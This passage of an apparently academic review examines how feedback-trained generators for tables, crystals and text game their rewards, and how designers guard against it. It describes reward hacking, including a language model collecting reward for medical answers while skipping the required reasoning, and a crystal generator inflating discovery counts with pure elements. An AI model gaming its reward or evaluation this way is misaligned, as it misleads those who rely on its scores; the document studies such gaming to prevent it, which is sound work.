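Other table generators trained on feedback also leave out group fairness. *Causal-Aware Generative Adversarial Networks with Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) adds to the usual realism loss a weighted reward for reproducing the real table's causal graph. The reward counts missing, extra and reversed arrows, but not whether an effect is positive or negative. If higher income makes repayment more likely in the real table, a synthetic table showing the opposite could still earn the full graph reward, and only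 the realism term would penalise it.

*ReTabSyn* (Lin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses no learned scorer, so the generator has none to exploit. It takes a real or augmented row, changes one value, and trains the generator to prefer the original row. In 70% of cases the changed value is the outcome label, so the feedback directly discourages uninformative labels. The feedback does not address fairness, because the preferred rows carry any bias in the real table.

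The clearest case of gaming comes from materials science. In *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026) rewarded a generator for proposing crystals that were stable, new and varied. They judged stability against known competing materials, and gave no score to crystals with too few known competitors for a reliable judgement. These crystals became a safe choice because they could never lose points. Their share of the output rose from 19% to 58% during training, and nearly all the growth came from pure elements in new arrangements. A standard benchmark counted these as discoveries, although they are of no interest as new materials. The table gives the results for 2,500 proposals from each generator.

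| Generator | Counted as discoveries | Pure elements | Compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the reward | 336 | 7 | 329 |
| Trained without a guard | 939 | 502 | 437 |
| Trained with a guard | 1,138 | 4 | 1,134 |

The guard gives every pure element the lowest score. Without it, the headline count nearly tripled, but the number of new compounds rose by only a third. Generating pure elements was the fifth exploit that Prakash and colleagues had encountered, and each needed its own change to the reward. In an earlier version, the generator had drifted towards compounds containing fluorine. They tried a KL penalty for moving away from the original generator, but at the strength they tried, the fluorine share still rose from 12% to 60%.

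One term can account for most of the rise in a combined score without the generator gaming it. When Prakash and colleagues trained their crystal generator on another team's reward, the total rose by 17%, from 1.551 to 1.811. About two thirds of the increase came from the variety of compositions and under a third from energy, the term that reflects stability. They checked for an exploit and concluded that there was none, since the share of stable crystals had also risen, from 27% to 32%. The more likely problem was that the reward rescaled every term to between 0 and 1 in each batch, although the natural spread of energy was about 60 times that of variety. That left only about 30% of the useful feedback in the energy term.

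### Fairness by making every group worse

Older evidence that does involve fairness comes from image classifiers. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) trained networks on photographs of celebrities with a penalty for violating equal opportunity between men and women. As the penalty grew, the gap narrowed and overall accuracy fell. This was worse than an ordinary trade-off because accuracy also fell for the group with the worst results. Several other fairness methods also made every group worse off, the best-served group most of all.

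They trace this to the size of the networks, which can classify almost every training image correctly. The groups' true positive rates are already nearly equal on those images, so the penalty has little to correct. The differences appear on new images, and making the network less accurate for everyone can narrow them. At the extreme, a random or constant classifier satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds perfectly.

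This may be less of a problem for tables. Zietlow and colleagues expect fairness penalties to work better on typical tabular data, where noisy labels prevent a model from fitting every row. But the inefficient models that Tanji and colleagues found in 2026 came from tabular census data.

Zietlow and colleagues propose a method that uses held-out images to find the group on which the network performs worst, then generates more varied synthetic training images for that group. It was the only method they tested that raised accuracy for the disadvantaged group.

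### Making the score harder to game

A designer can set a minimum utility, so that no gain in fairness can make up for falling below it. In the opening example, a minimum of 0.5 on the rescaled measure excludes the constant model whatever the weight on fairness, but a minimum accuracy of 75% would not. Training may also settle just above the minimum, so the designer should choose a level that would be acceptable as the final result.

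Training can also separate the terms. Nagesh and colleagues argue that fairness shouldn't compete with reconstructing rows accurately, and they train the first stage of their generator without a fairness term. This stops the first stage from trading accuracy for fairness, but it can't fix a poorly chosen fairness target, such as the equal group sizes their generator aims for.

Measuring utility separately for each group reveals failures that an average can hide. If a model is 85% accurate for group a, which contains 90% of people, and 55% accurate for group b, its overall accuracy is 82%. Zietlow and colleagues recommend reporting the accuracy of the worst-served group. They warn against using that group's true positive rate instead, because a model that predicts a positive outcome for everyone scores 100%. Even worst-group accuracy overstates performance when positive outcomes are rare,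 as in the earlier autism example. The true positive rate minus the false positive rate is stricter, because a model that makes the same prediction for everyone scores zero in every group.

The crystal experiments suggest a further precaution for small groups. If an analyst skips any group with fewer than, say, 50 synthetic rows because its results would be too noisy, a generator could avoid being tested on a group by producing only 49 rows for it. Fixing the group sizes in advance, or counting a group that is too small as a failure, prevents this.

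Auditors that weren't used in training can detect problems that the training auditor missed. If a generator was trained against a logistic regression, the analyst could test its output with decision trees and neural networks. The audit should use real people's group membership, since the synthetic group column may be wrong. Prakash and colleagues made a similar check with quantum-mechanical calculations that no reward had used, and the results agreed with 63 of 67 stability claims. They also retrained the generator without the reward terms that overlapped most with their benchmark, and about 80% of the improvement remained. If the designer adjusts the generator after every audit, the auditor soon stops being independent, because the audit has become part of the training.

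Penalties for known exploits are easier to add but cover less. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Tarek and Beheshti (2025) trained a language model to reason through medical questions before answering. Some responses earned the reward while skipping the reasoning or putting it in the wrong place. Tarek and Beheshti subtracted a separate penalty for each fault and reported less gaming with good accuracy. One penalty compares the response with a list of giveaway phrases such as "the correct answer is", so a differently worded shortcut might escape it.

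Reporting each term separately shows where an improvement came from. *InterTab* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions about tables, does this for its reward. Its method scored about 0.158 higher than the baseline, but only 0.046 of that came from more correct answers. Better use of tools contributed 0.061 and correct formatting 0.048. *InterTab* therefore warns against reading the total as a measure of accuracy.

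Separate terms can also guide training. *DISCO-TAB* (Ilaty, Shirazi and colleagues, 2026) scores synthetic medical records at four levels, from single values up to the whole row, because one overall score doesn't show which part of a record is wrong. It also increases the reward for rare outcomes so the generator doesn't neglect them. It has no term for demographic groups, so a common outcome in a small group would get no extra weight.

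Reporting every term separately would not have revealed the pure elements, because they were stable, unique and new by the benchmark's definitions. Prakash and colleagues exposed them by sorting the discoveries by number of elements. The equivalent for a synthetic table is to break down every term by group and outcome, and to report the number of rows in each combination.
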